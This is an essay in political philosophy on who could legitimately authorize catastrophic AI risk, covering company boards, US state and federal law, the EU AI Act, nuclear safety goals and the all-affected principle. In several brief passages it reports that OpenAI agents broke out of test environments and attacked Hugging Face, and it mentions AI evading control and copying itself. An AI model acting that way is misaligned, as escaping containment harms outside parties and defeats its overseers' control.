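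The reply may well be right about safety in some cases. But central bankers have a mandate that company directors lack, because legislatures create central banks, set their goals and can change the law if they fail. The reply also assumes that directors are independent, well staffed and able to resist the people who profit from going ahead, and OpenAI's record so far gives mixed support for that. Even if excellent directors were likely to choose well, that wouldn't give them the right to decide for others, just as investing wisely doesn't give someone the right to invest a stranger's savings without asking.

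The argument for expert boards is stronger when boards refuse a risk than when they accept one. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because people ordinarily have no complaint against a company that declines to put them in danger. A developer may object that refusing lets careless rivals go ahead, but those rivals would then have to justify the risk. If a model carried a serious chance of catastrophe, the same directors would need someone else's permission to proceed with it. It therefore makes sense to give a board a veto without treating its approval as enough.

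## National legislatures and their electorates

An elected legislature comes closer to Thompson's model than any board or shareholders' meeting. The principals in his model are citizens, and citizens elect legislators with one vote each, regardless of wealth. Legislators debate in public, so others can judge whether a dangerous project is the lesser evil. Legislators can also summon executives, demand documents and forbid a project, and courts can punish a developer that continues anyway. Every few years, legislators face re-election. In principle, a legislature could meet all four conditions for an authorizer, at least for people inside the country.

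A legislature that permitted such a risk would also implicate its electorate. *Compromise*, a collection of essays in political philosophy, describes a "textbook model" of dirty hands in which lawmakers who pass an unjust bill take all the blame, and even a citizen who campaigned for the bill bears none. On Thompson's account, that citizen shares the guilt. If Congress voted to let a developer run a 1% risk of killing everyone, American citizens would share responsibility for that decision.

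### Permitting, regulating and staying silent

Legislatures occasionally permit a grave risk explicitly. In the 1950s, American companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations because a major accident could bankrupt them. A government study in March 1957 estimated that the worst accident might kill about 3,400 people. That September, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability for an accident and committed the government to paying part of the damages. Legislators knew what kind of disaster was possible and had an estimate of its size, but no reliable figure for its probability. They accepted the risk openly because they thought the country needed nuclear power. That looks like authorization in Thompson's sense. The Act could limit what victims recovered in court, but it couldn't waive their complaint about the accident, and it arguably gave them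 a second complaint about the limited compensation.

More often, a legislature allows an activity by regulating it. Regulation approves a risk when lawmakers have considered the risk itself and decided how much of it people should bear. Legislators who set a speed limit of 65 miles per hour know that people will die in crashes at 60, and they have accepted those deaths so that people can get around. But a law that makes restaurants report cases of food poisoning doesn't permit them to cause it. A reporting rule does assume that the activity will continue, so the claim that the legislature has allowed it is partly true. Still, it would be odd to treat a request for information as approval of whatever is reported.

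A legislature can also do nothing, which doesn't necessarily mean it approves of what a developer does. Legislators may not have understood a danger, may be unable to agree on a remedy or may be waiting for more evidence. The developer might argue that it needs no permission because people in a free country may do anything the law doesn't forbid, but this is correct only about its legal position.

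Legislators can still be responsible if they stay silent. According to Dobel, Thompson counts an official's omission as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, and he excuses only people who acted in ignorance or under compulsion. After years of public warnings from the heads of AI companies, members of Congress could hardly plead ignorance. They would share the blame for a catastrophe they could have prevented, even if they had never approved the risk.

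### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly a reporting law. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

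- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition sets a minimum level of harm but no higher levels, so it puts a danger to 51 people in the same category as a danger to 8.2 billion.

SB 53 sets no acceptable level for this risk. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they choose their own thresholds and precautions. A developer that published a lax framework and followed it would apparently comply. Nobody can block a model's release under the law, since the developer may publish its risk report at the same time as the model. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company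 subject to it.

The legislature doesn't seem to have thought it was accepting the risk on anyone's behalf. In its findings, it described the aim as more transparency and said that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. The law leaves every other legal duty and remedy in place, so a developer couldn't cite compliance with it as a general license to endanger people.

SB 53 also doesn't give legislators all the information they would need to authorize the risk. Large developers regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which the public has no right to see. The office may pass reports of serious incidents to the legislature, but the law has no similar provision for the summaries, which are more relevant to whether a project should continue.

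California's legislators had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

New York's legislators came closer to setting a limit. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The bill therefore implied that some risks were acceptable. Judges would have decided which, and could have stopped violations at the attorney general's request. But the bill's definition of deployment excluded training and testing, which left a large gap. The ban would probably not have covered OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging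 Face during tests. The state Senate passed the bill almost unanimously in June 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The replacement, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the ban on unreasonable risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that its definition of catastrophic risk is identical to California's. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which mainly lists names, addresses, owners and contacts. This requirement is weaker than a licensing system,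 since the law provides no ground for rejecting a statement because a model is too dangerous.

New York's legislators considered forbidding unreasonable risks and then gave up the ban, but that didn't authorize developers to take such risks. Although giving up the ban was more than silence, legislators who take a weaker bill to get a governor's signature haven't agreed that the stronger one was wrong. The amended law, like California's, also preserves all other legal duties. The legislators may still deserve some blame for the omission.

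### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition is broader than California's and has no minimum number of deaths. The preamble mentions help with weapons, loss of human control and models that copy themselves.

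Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain afterwards, and a voluntary code of practice leaves developers to propose and defend their own criteria. But the Act does allow a public body, the European Commission, to restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal from the market. If the Commission examined a dangerous model and let it stay, Europeans would have some reason to regard the decision as made in their name.

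The EU's AI Act concerns the European market and requires developers to deal with systemic risks "at Union level". It would probably not apply to a model that a company trained in California and never offered in Europe, even though the model could kill Europeans as easily as Californians if it escaped the company's control.

### Congress and the proposed ban

The US Congress has mostly not legislated on catastrophic AI risk. A 2025 Senate bill would have created a mandatory review of the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that didn't cooperate. The last action recorded in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is the bill's referral to a committee on 29 September 2025.

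Developers benefit from this inaction only because the law lets them proceed unless Congress acts. Congress could reverse that default. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. If Congress deadlocked under that bill, the halt would continue and hold the industry back.

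In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader measure. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and on systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban in effect sets the acceptable risk from these systems at zero. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

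The bill's sponsors want to stop most of what developers are doing, but the bill would also create the clearest way to authorize some of it. Developers would have to ask an agency for approval, and the agency could grant or refuse it. Neither California nor New York offers such a decision. Whether the agency's approval counted as the citizens' own would depend on what Congress had told the agency to accept.

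The bill's drafting is a weakness here. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that it also prohibits any system with one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors have said that current models can automate research. On that reading, legislators who thought they were banning a future machine would also ban tools their constituents use at work. People need to understand what a ban covers, just as they need to understand what they are approving. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. This would give Congress a narrower question, but Reason notes that the existing bill never defines recursive self-improvement.

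To authorize the risk, members of Congress would have to vote for something that accepted it. Debating the ban and voting it down would not be enough, though developers might call that permission and it would be better evidence of approval than a bill forgotten in committee. Members could vote no because they disliked the definitions, the prison terms or the new department, while still believing that nobody should risk human extinction.

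### Elections, polls and referendums

American voters have never decided whether to authorize catastrophic AI risk. AI was a newly prominent issue in the midterm elections of November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, but candidates talked about it mainly in connection with jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis in Transformer, concluded that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that groups campaigning for AI safety did well and that strong legislation had become much more likely. People who chose a candidate because of their electricity bills expressed no view on human extinction, and if the overall result reflected any view on catastrophic risk, it was hardly one in favor of taking it.

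Polls have the advantage of measuring opinion on one issue at a time. Cappelletti reports a 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC in which 53% of Americans were "extremely" or "very" concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. That is a different worry from losing control of AI. Even a poll about extinction wouldn't authorize anything, because respondents answer in a few seconds, usually without the developer's evidence, and their answers bind nobody. Polls are more useful for challenging a developer's claim to have the public's implicit approval, which would be hard to sustain if most people said they opposed the gamble.

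A referendum lets voters decide a specific question. In November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to start up a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted no, and the plant never opened, even though its builders had already spent the money. By contrast, Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive within days of the directors dismissing him.

Thompson evidently sees referendums as part of representative government, judging by the title of an essay listed on Harvard University's *Publications* page for him, "Why Representative Democracy Requires Referendums". The US Constitution makes no provision for a national referendum, though many states hold their own. If Congress found a way to organize one on whether developers may run a stated level of risk, a yes vote would be stronger approval than an ordinary election could give, because the voters would have made the decision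 themselves and no one would have to guess what they had meant by electing a particular senator.

It would be weaker in other ways. Voters can't question engineers for a week or read confidential test results, so they would depend on legislators or independent experts to learn what the risk was. A legislator may have to defend her vote at the next election, but voters don't have to answer for theirs, and nobody can remove them from the electorate for voting recklessly. *What Will You Tell Them When They Ask You?* (2026), an article in the journal Political Theory, describes ordinary citizens in a democracy as formally unaccountable, as they were in classical Athens.

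One vote also couldn't cover every later model. Austrians knew which power station they were voting on, but a developer may not know what its next system can do until after training. Voters could approve a class of projects with a limit on the risk, but someone would have to check each new model against that limit and stop any that exceeded it.

### Legislators and people without power

In Thompson's chapter on legislative ethics, as Dobel describes it, legislators must do more than add up voters' preferences. They must weigh the common good against constituents' individual interests, and distinguish what constituents say they want from what is really at stake for them. They may trade votes and protect their own power, but only if they can still judge important legislation on its merits. Thompson also urges them to take more seriously their duty to represent constituents who don't vote or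 are otherwise powerless.

For AI risk, this duty covers many people. The United States has more than 70 million children, who can't vote and have more years to lose than anyone else. Some adults have lost the right to vote because of a criminal conviction, and others work too many hours to follow politics. AI companies, by contrast, can pay for lobbyists. A senator who supported a dangerous project in return for a data center in her state would fail Thompson's test even if most of her voters wanted the jobs, because she would not be judging the project on its merits.

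Thompson's demand therefore makes a legislature a better authorizer than a poll of current voters, because it gives members a reason to speak for everyone they represent, including people who will never reward them for it. But no member of Congress represents the farmer in Bolivia, however much a conscientious senator may care what happens to her.

### Voting on a risk to other countries

In 2000, two decades after Austrians rejected their own nuclear plant, the Czech Republic started a reactor at Temelín, not far from the Austrian border. Austrian protesters blocked border crossings, and in 2002 more than 900,000 people signed a petition against the plant. The two governments negotiated over safety and information, but the reactor kept running. The Czech state could approve the reactor only on behalf of Czech citizens, so it couldn't waive the complaints of Austrians who lived near it.

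The same limit applies to AI on a far larger scale. About 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election. If as many voted in a referendum on a developer's gamble, a bare majority would be about 78 million people, fewer than 1% of those at risk. Their vote could make American citizens co-authors of the gamble, but it would not address the complaints of people abroad.

A defender of national decisions can reply that states constantly make decisions that affect foreigners. They license power stations near borders and factories that pollute shared rivers. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, governments in poor countries find it harder to repay their dollar debts. If every such decision needed the approval of everyone it affected, no country could govern itself, and the Paralysis Problem would return with nations in place of neighbors. On this view, the Czechs were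 entitled to decide for themselves how to generate electricity, even if Austrians objected.

This reply is right about most policies. Having no vote in another country doesn't by itself give a person a veto over what that country does. The reply also fits Hansson's idea of a fair system of risk-taking, since Austrians impose some risks on Czechs too, and both gain from trade and from running their own affairs. But a practice can be common and still give the people it affects grounds for complaint. Islanders who lose their homes to rising seas can reasonably object to emissions that other countries' laws allowed.

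The case for national discretion also weakens as the harm grows. When a country sets its own interest rates, its neighbors can respond with their own policies, and the country can later compensate people it has hurt. Human extinction would leave no one to respond or be compensated. A nation's right to govern itself is a poor justification for an act that could end self-government everywhere else, and international law already places some limits on the harm a state may let cross its borders. Thompson defines the central question about policy as what could justify enforcing it as law when citizens disagree, or when the people concerned belong to different nations, and a majority vote in one of those nations can't settle that question alone.

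Congress might answer that its gamble protected foreigners too, because a less careful country would otherwise build the same systems. If that were true, the risk might be justified, and Americans who openly approved it would have democratic dirty hands in Thompson's sense. They would still have wronged people abroad, who never had a chance to examine or reject the claim. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Sanders said that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future", according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but an American agency would decide which other systems to approve.

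## Regulators and government agencies

No legislature can examine every new AI model. Even if one voted to accept some risk, an agency would usually have to decide which models qualify. Voters elect legislators, who pass a law giving the agency that job, and the agency grants or refuses a permit. If each of them passes authority on to the next, a permit signed by an unelected official can still be the citizens' decision. The United States already approves medicines this way. Congress requires evidence that a new drug is safe and effective, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges whether a particular drug meets that standard.

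### What an agency may approve

An agency can't pass on more authority than it received. The FDA may approve a cancer drug that will kill a few of the patients who take it, because Congress gave it the job of weighing a drug's dangers against its benefits. But the FDA couldn't approve a useless drug to help American exports. Similarly, an agency that protects computer networks may decide that a model isn't dangerously good at hacking, but that wouldn't mean citizens had authorized a risk of human extinction, because nobody gave the agency the power to decide whether to take that risk.

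Legislators often write vague laws and leave agencies to work out what they require. Some of this is unavoidable, but the graver the question, the harder it is to believe that legislators settled it with a vague law. The US Supreme Court applied a version of this idea in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which held that the Environmental Protection Agency needed clear authorization from Congress before it could push power companies across the country away from coal. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

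These rulings limit what agencies may forbid, but their reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to what agencies may permit in the citizens' name. If an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to restrict coal, it would be strange if it could accept a risk to everyone's life under a law that doesn't mention such a risk.

### Answering to a principal and answering to a standard

In *Accountability*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2014) distinguishes forensic accountability from agent-accountability. In forensic accountability, a tribunal judges someone's conduct by a pre-existing standard, as a court does when it tries a corrupt ruler. In agent-accountability, an agent owes an account to a principal, who chooses the criteria for judging the agent and can dismiss him. Waldron's example is a realtor he has hired to help him buy a house. Even if the realtor has broken no law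 and done an excellent job, he has to explain what he has been doing whenever his client asks.

A good regulator is accountable in both ways. Courts can check whether it followed its statute, and legislators can question its leaders about whether the statute's aims still make sense. An agency that answered only to courts could lawfully approve a reckless project and owe nobody any further explanation. If it answered only to legislators, a person harmed by an unlawful permit would have to hope that a politician took an interest. Agent-accountability matters more for authorization, because citizens are principals only if they can decide for themselves what to demand of the people acting for them.

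Waldron also thinks the agent has to supply the information, in a form the principal can understand if at all possible. On his view, voters' ignorance of what officials do is a failure by the officials rather than the voters' problem.

### How the nuclear regulator set an acceptable risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has openly stated how much risk of death it considers acceptable, which no AI regulator has yet done. Congress requires the NRC to ensure adequate protection of public health and safety but has left it to decide how much risk that standard allows.

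The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on safety goals for reactors after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, traces the goals to recommendations by the president's commission on the accident, and adds that people discussed them in many forums before the NRC adopted them. In an early draft, the NRC offered "preliminary views on the acceptable level of risks" and said it hoped the public would understand the criteria behind its decisions. It published a proposal in February 1982, adopted a provisional version in 1983 and evaluated it for two years. It approved the final statement in June 1986, less than two months after the Chernobyl disaster.

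The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set two numerical goals:

- An average person near a nuclear plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- People in the area near a plant should face a risk of fatal cancer from its operation no greater than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

At the time, accidents killed roughly one American in 2,000 each year and cancer one in 500, so the goals came to about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year. The choice of 0.1% was a value judgment that calculation could not settle. Many industry commenters preferred 1%, which would have allowed ten times the risk. But anyone who thought the final figure too lax or too strict had a specific number to dispute and could ask Congress to overrule it.

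The goals are weaker than they look. They belong to a policy statement, not a binding regulation, although the statement has influenced how the NRC decides whether to make owners improve existing plants. They also depend on calculations whose results can change a great deal. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of the NRC, compares two Tennessee plants, Watts Bar and Sequoyah, which have the same design and operator. The original calculation made an accident at Watts Bar about 13 times more likely than at Sequoyah. After some recalculations, it was only twice as likely.

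### What a safety goal for AI would need

An AI regulator could also start with a familiar risk and allow developers to add a small fraction of it. Human extinction has no everyday equivalent, but Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated in *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019) that its yearly probability from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Allowing 0.1% of that would set a limit of at most 1 in 14 million a year. If a developer released one model a year with a 1% chance of killing everyone, the risk would be at least 140,000 times the limit.

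The nuclear goals limit the risk to each person near a plant, regardless of how many people live there. This matters little for a reactor, which has a limited number of neighbors, but AI could expose everyone. If a model added a 1 in 2 million annual risk of death for every person alive, it would meet the first nuclear goal, but the expected toll would be about 4,100 deaths a year. An AI regulator would therefore need to limit the total harm as well as the risk to each person.

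It would also need a way to tell whether a developer had met the limit, which is much harder. Engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup systems, but AI developers can't yet do the same for a loss of control. The NRC partly avoids the difficulty of measuring very rare deaths by using a more common event, severe damage to a reactor's core, as a guide. It aims for no more than about one such event in 10,000 years of operation. An AI regulator could likewise limit how often models break out of their test environments, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. These breakouts happen often enough to count, but a low count would be reassuring only if they are early signs of something worse.

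The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally licensed a plant's construction before separately licensing its operation, so it can refuse permission before there is anything dangerous to switch on. For AI, the equivalent would be permission to train and test a model, followed by a second decision about whether to allow its release.

Congress would also have to pass a law allowing a regulator to accept some small chance of catastrophe, and few members would want to defend that vote. Without such a law, an agency that chose how much risk to accept would be deciding on its own.

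### American practice in 2026

The US government did nearly the opposite in 2026. It gained real power over the release of AI models but published very little about how it would use that power.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens with praise for American innovation and a commitment not to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), developers may voluntarily give the government access to a new model for 30 days before they share it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models the order covers.

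Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order doesn't specify who counts as a trusted partner or when the general public may use a model. It adds that agencies were to design the framework with AI developers, and that the order names no other group. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* points out that the White House chief of staff has a role in deciding which models to cover. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift in federal policy from making AI systems follow human values to protecting them and other systems from attack. So a favorable review under the order would probably give citizens little information about the risk of losing control of a model.

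The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice the controls forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. Both models returned on 1 July (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

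OpenAI then limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, reports that the administration cleared a broad launch in July. By late June, a commentator on the other side of politics had reached much the same conclusion about licensing in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

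No shareholder vote or board decision examined so far shows such a clear power to refuse. It is less clear that the models' return on 1 July authorized anything. An order that disclaims licensing can't easily grant a license, and the government may only have stopped forbidding the models. Congress wrote the export-control law to keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands abroad. It never asked the Commerce Department to decide how much danger Americans should accept at home, and it exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. The Center for American Progress argues that the new system has no explicit basis in statute, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

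A defender of the administration could reply that voters also elect presidents, so a shorter chain runs from voters through the president to the Commerce Department. That reply is fair, since Thompson's account covers presidents too. But Trump campaigned on repealing his predecessor's AI order and promised less regulation, so voters can hardly have given advance approval to government control over releases. They could still judge that control afterwards if they knew what it involved.

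CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the Trump administration finalized its framework for testing AI models in August but hadn't released it to the public. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce the key documents.

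On 30 October officials told the group that they were withholding all 30 records they had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) notes that one of these was the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July. The group had also asked for records identifying the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme. Some of the withheld records may contain secrets or lawyers' confidential advice, but the government could name the statute it relies on without releasing any of that or giving hackers much help.

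*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an accord of voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed in September. Critics can quote its promises, but in Waldron's terms a voluntary promise doesn't make the companies agents of the public, because the public didn't set the terms and can't dismiss the companies.

### The EU's AI Office

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, works under a published law, the AI Act. The Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, a separate category that includes software for screening job applicants. Developers that had a general-purpose model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

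The European Commission can demand documents from a developer and test a model, or appoint experts to test it, before deciding whether to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. A company with annual revenue of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion, while California's law allows at most $1 million per violation.

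But developers don't need the AI Office's permission before they release a model, so a dangerous one could be on sale in Europe only because officials hadn't examined it yet. Voters' control over the Office is also indirect. Europeans elect a parliament, which approves a Commission that national governments have largely chosen. The parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but it can't remove the official who misjudged a model. Europeans can at least look up what the AI Office may do and on what grounds, which gives them a standard to judge it by.

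### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A discovery by the two leading American developers tested how such decisions are made when there are good reasons for secrecy. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these posed no immediate threat to the public and did not name the affected algorithms. A flaw in cryptography would not end human control, but officials might well handle evidence of a more dangerous ability in the same way.

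The US government heard about the weaknesses first. The companies say they reported them promptly and consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". On 2 December, the public learned that something was wrong when the National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster switch to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The Americans briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The companies' statement doesn't mention any foreign government, although people in other countries use the same internet.

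The first warnings confused people. The NSA wrote of "a significant threat", but on the same day it joined two other federal bodies in a statement that found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. They may be compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but outsiders couldn't check. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how bad the problem was. Bitcoin plunged, and a US official assured people that they didn't need to hoard food.

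Keeping the methods secret is easy to defend, because publishing them would help attackers before defenders had replaced the weak systems. It also follows security researchers' usual practice of warning whoever can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. The companies don't seem to keep methods secret out of habit. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* publicly described improved attacks on two algorithms, because the attacks affected no system then in use.

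The lack of public rules about who decides is harder to defend. The NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has some interest in flaws going unfixed. The US government addressed this conflict in 2017 by publishing the rules agencies use to decide whether to reveal software flaws or keep them for spying. This let the public approve a class of secret decisions without learning about each one. The joint statement doesn't mention those rules or any others.

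People could review this decision later, which would be impossible after a decision that ended in extinction. Once most organizations have replaced the weak cryptography, there will be much less reason to hide the methods. But the companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so nobody outside can check whether they reported them promptly, and they have set no date for releasing the records. A congressional committee could ask now, in a closed session, for the discovery dates and a release date for the records.

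None of this settles whether the companies should be building models that can find such weaknesses. They argue in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is the lesser-evil claim again, and it may well be true here, but the people asked to believe it can't see the evidence.

### Expert discretion and what citizens can judge

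There are strong reasons to leave many decisions to agencies. Their staff can study evidence that most voters and legislators have no time to understand, and they can act within days. Secrecy can also be useful, because a developer that knew the questions in the NSA's classified tests could train a model to pass them, and a published list of a model's hacking skills could help criminals.

This argument depends on the agencies having the expertise. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, said after the June withdrawal that the government had hired no experts for the work, and he called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (quoted in PYMNTS). Khan worked for the other party's president and may judge the system harshly, but the secrecy makes it hard to show that he is wrong.

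The argument also doesn't justify keeping everything secret. Nuclear plants keep the details of their defenses against saboteurs confidential, while the NRC's safety goals are public. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a similar division for AI, with classified tests but a public rule about which models the government will review. The government could also publish the level of risk it accepts and its reasons for refusing a model, leaving out sensitive details.

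An agency has standing to speak only for the people its legislature represents, so the NRC can accept a risk on behalf of Americans but not Canadians. An agency may easily meet the conditions on information and the power to refuse. In June, the Commerce Department presumably had evidence about Anthropic's models that the public lacked, and it clearly had the power to refuse. But an agency is itself an agent of the citizens, and its approval counts as theirs only if they can judge how it decides. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, so citizens couldn't tell whether the models were withdrawn as a necessary precaution or partly as a punishment, or what had changed by the time they came back.

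A secret standard therefore undermines both kinds of accountability, because courts have little to measure a decision against and citizens get no explanation of it. The best substitute is to let some members of Congress read the standard. Congressional committees have overseen secret intelligence work this way since the 1970s, and members who had read the AI framework could tell voters whether it was sound without revealing the tests. By August, several senators had written to the administration asking for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress.

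## People who bear the risk but have no vote

Nearly all the people whom an AI catastrophe could kill live outside the United States, and neither Congress nor an American agency can represent them. The usual argument for giving them a say is the all-affected principle, which holds that anyone whose interests are at stake in a decision should have a say in it. The political scientist Robert Dahl called it "very likely the best general principle of inclusion" and was reluctant to dismiss the idea that Latin Americans should vote in American elections, as Song recounts in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (2012). Taken literally, the principle would give a farmer in Bolivia a vote on what a company in California may build.

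### Affected by a decision or bound by a law

A rival principle, which Song calls the coercion principle and others call the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people whom a decision binds. A law backed by force overrides a person's own judgment about what to do, so the state owes her a say in making it. If a country raises its tariff on quinoa, a quinoa farmer abroad may earn less, but nobody has ordered her to do anything, so the principle gives her no say.

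The coercion principle can still apply across borders. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that a state's border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, because the state threatens force against anyone who enters without permission. He concludes that the state owes foreigners a say in those controls.

The two principles lead to different answers about AI risk. If Congress let a developer take a 1% risk of killing everyone, the farmer would not have to obey that law. The coercion principle would therefore apparently give her no vote, even though she could be killed, which is a good reason to doubt that the principle covers everyone who deserves a vote. If humans permanently lost control, she might have to live under rules enforced by AI systems, but she would then be subject to those systems rather than to the American law that let someone build them.

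In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) reconstruct the most credible version of the rival all-subjected principle and still find serious difficulties in it. They suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle, which makes sense because being bound by a law is one way of being affected.

### Goodin's worldwide electorate

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that the all-affected principle, followed to its limit, gives virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything. Suppose a district has to choose a site for a chemical plant, and only people whom the decision actually affects may vote. Which families end up living next to the plant depends on the result, and the result depends on who votes, so the organizers would need to know the outcome before they could list the voters. Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone who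 might be affected by "any possible question that might possibly appear on any possible ballot".

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can't draw the boundaries of democratic communities, which was its original purpose.

Song thinks a worldwide electorate would damage democracy. To be political equals, citizens need roughly similar chances to influence a decision as well as the formal right to vote. Those chances depend partly on money, knowledge and free time, which are even more unequal across the world than within most countries. Citizens also need enough solidarity to listen to each other and to give way sometimes, expecting others to do the same for them another time. States have built up some of this trust, but humanity as a whole has little. People in a huge electorate also have less reason to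 think their vote matters.

She has a separate objection to letting only the people affected by each decision vote on it. The electorate would then change from one decision to the next. Representatives wouldn't know whom they were acting for, and much of politics would turn into arguments about who was allowed to take part.

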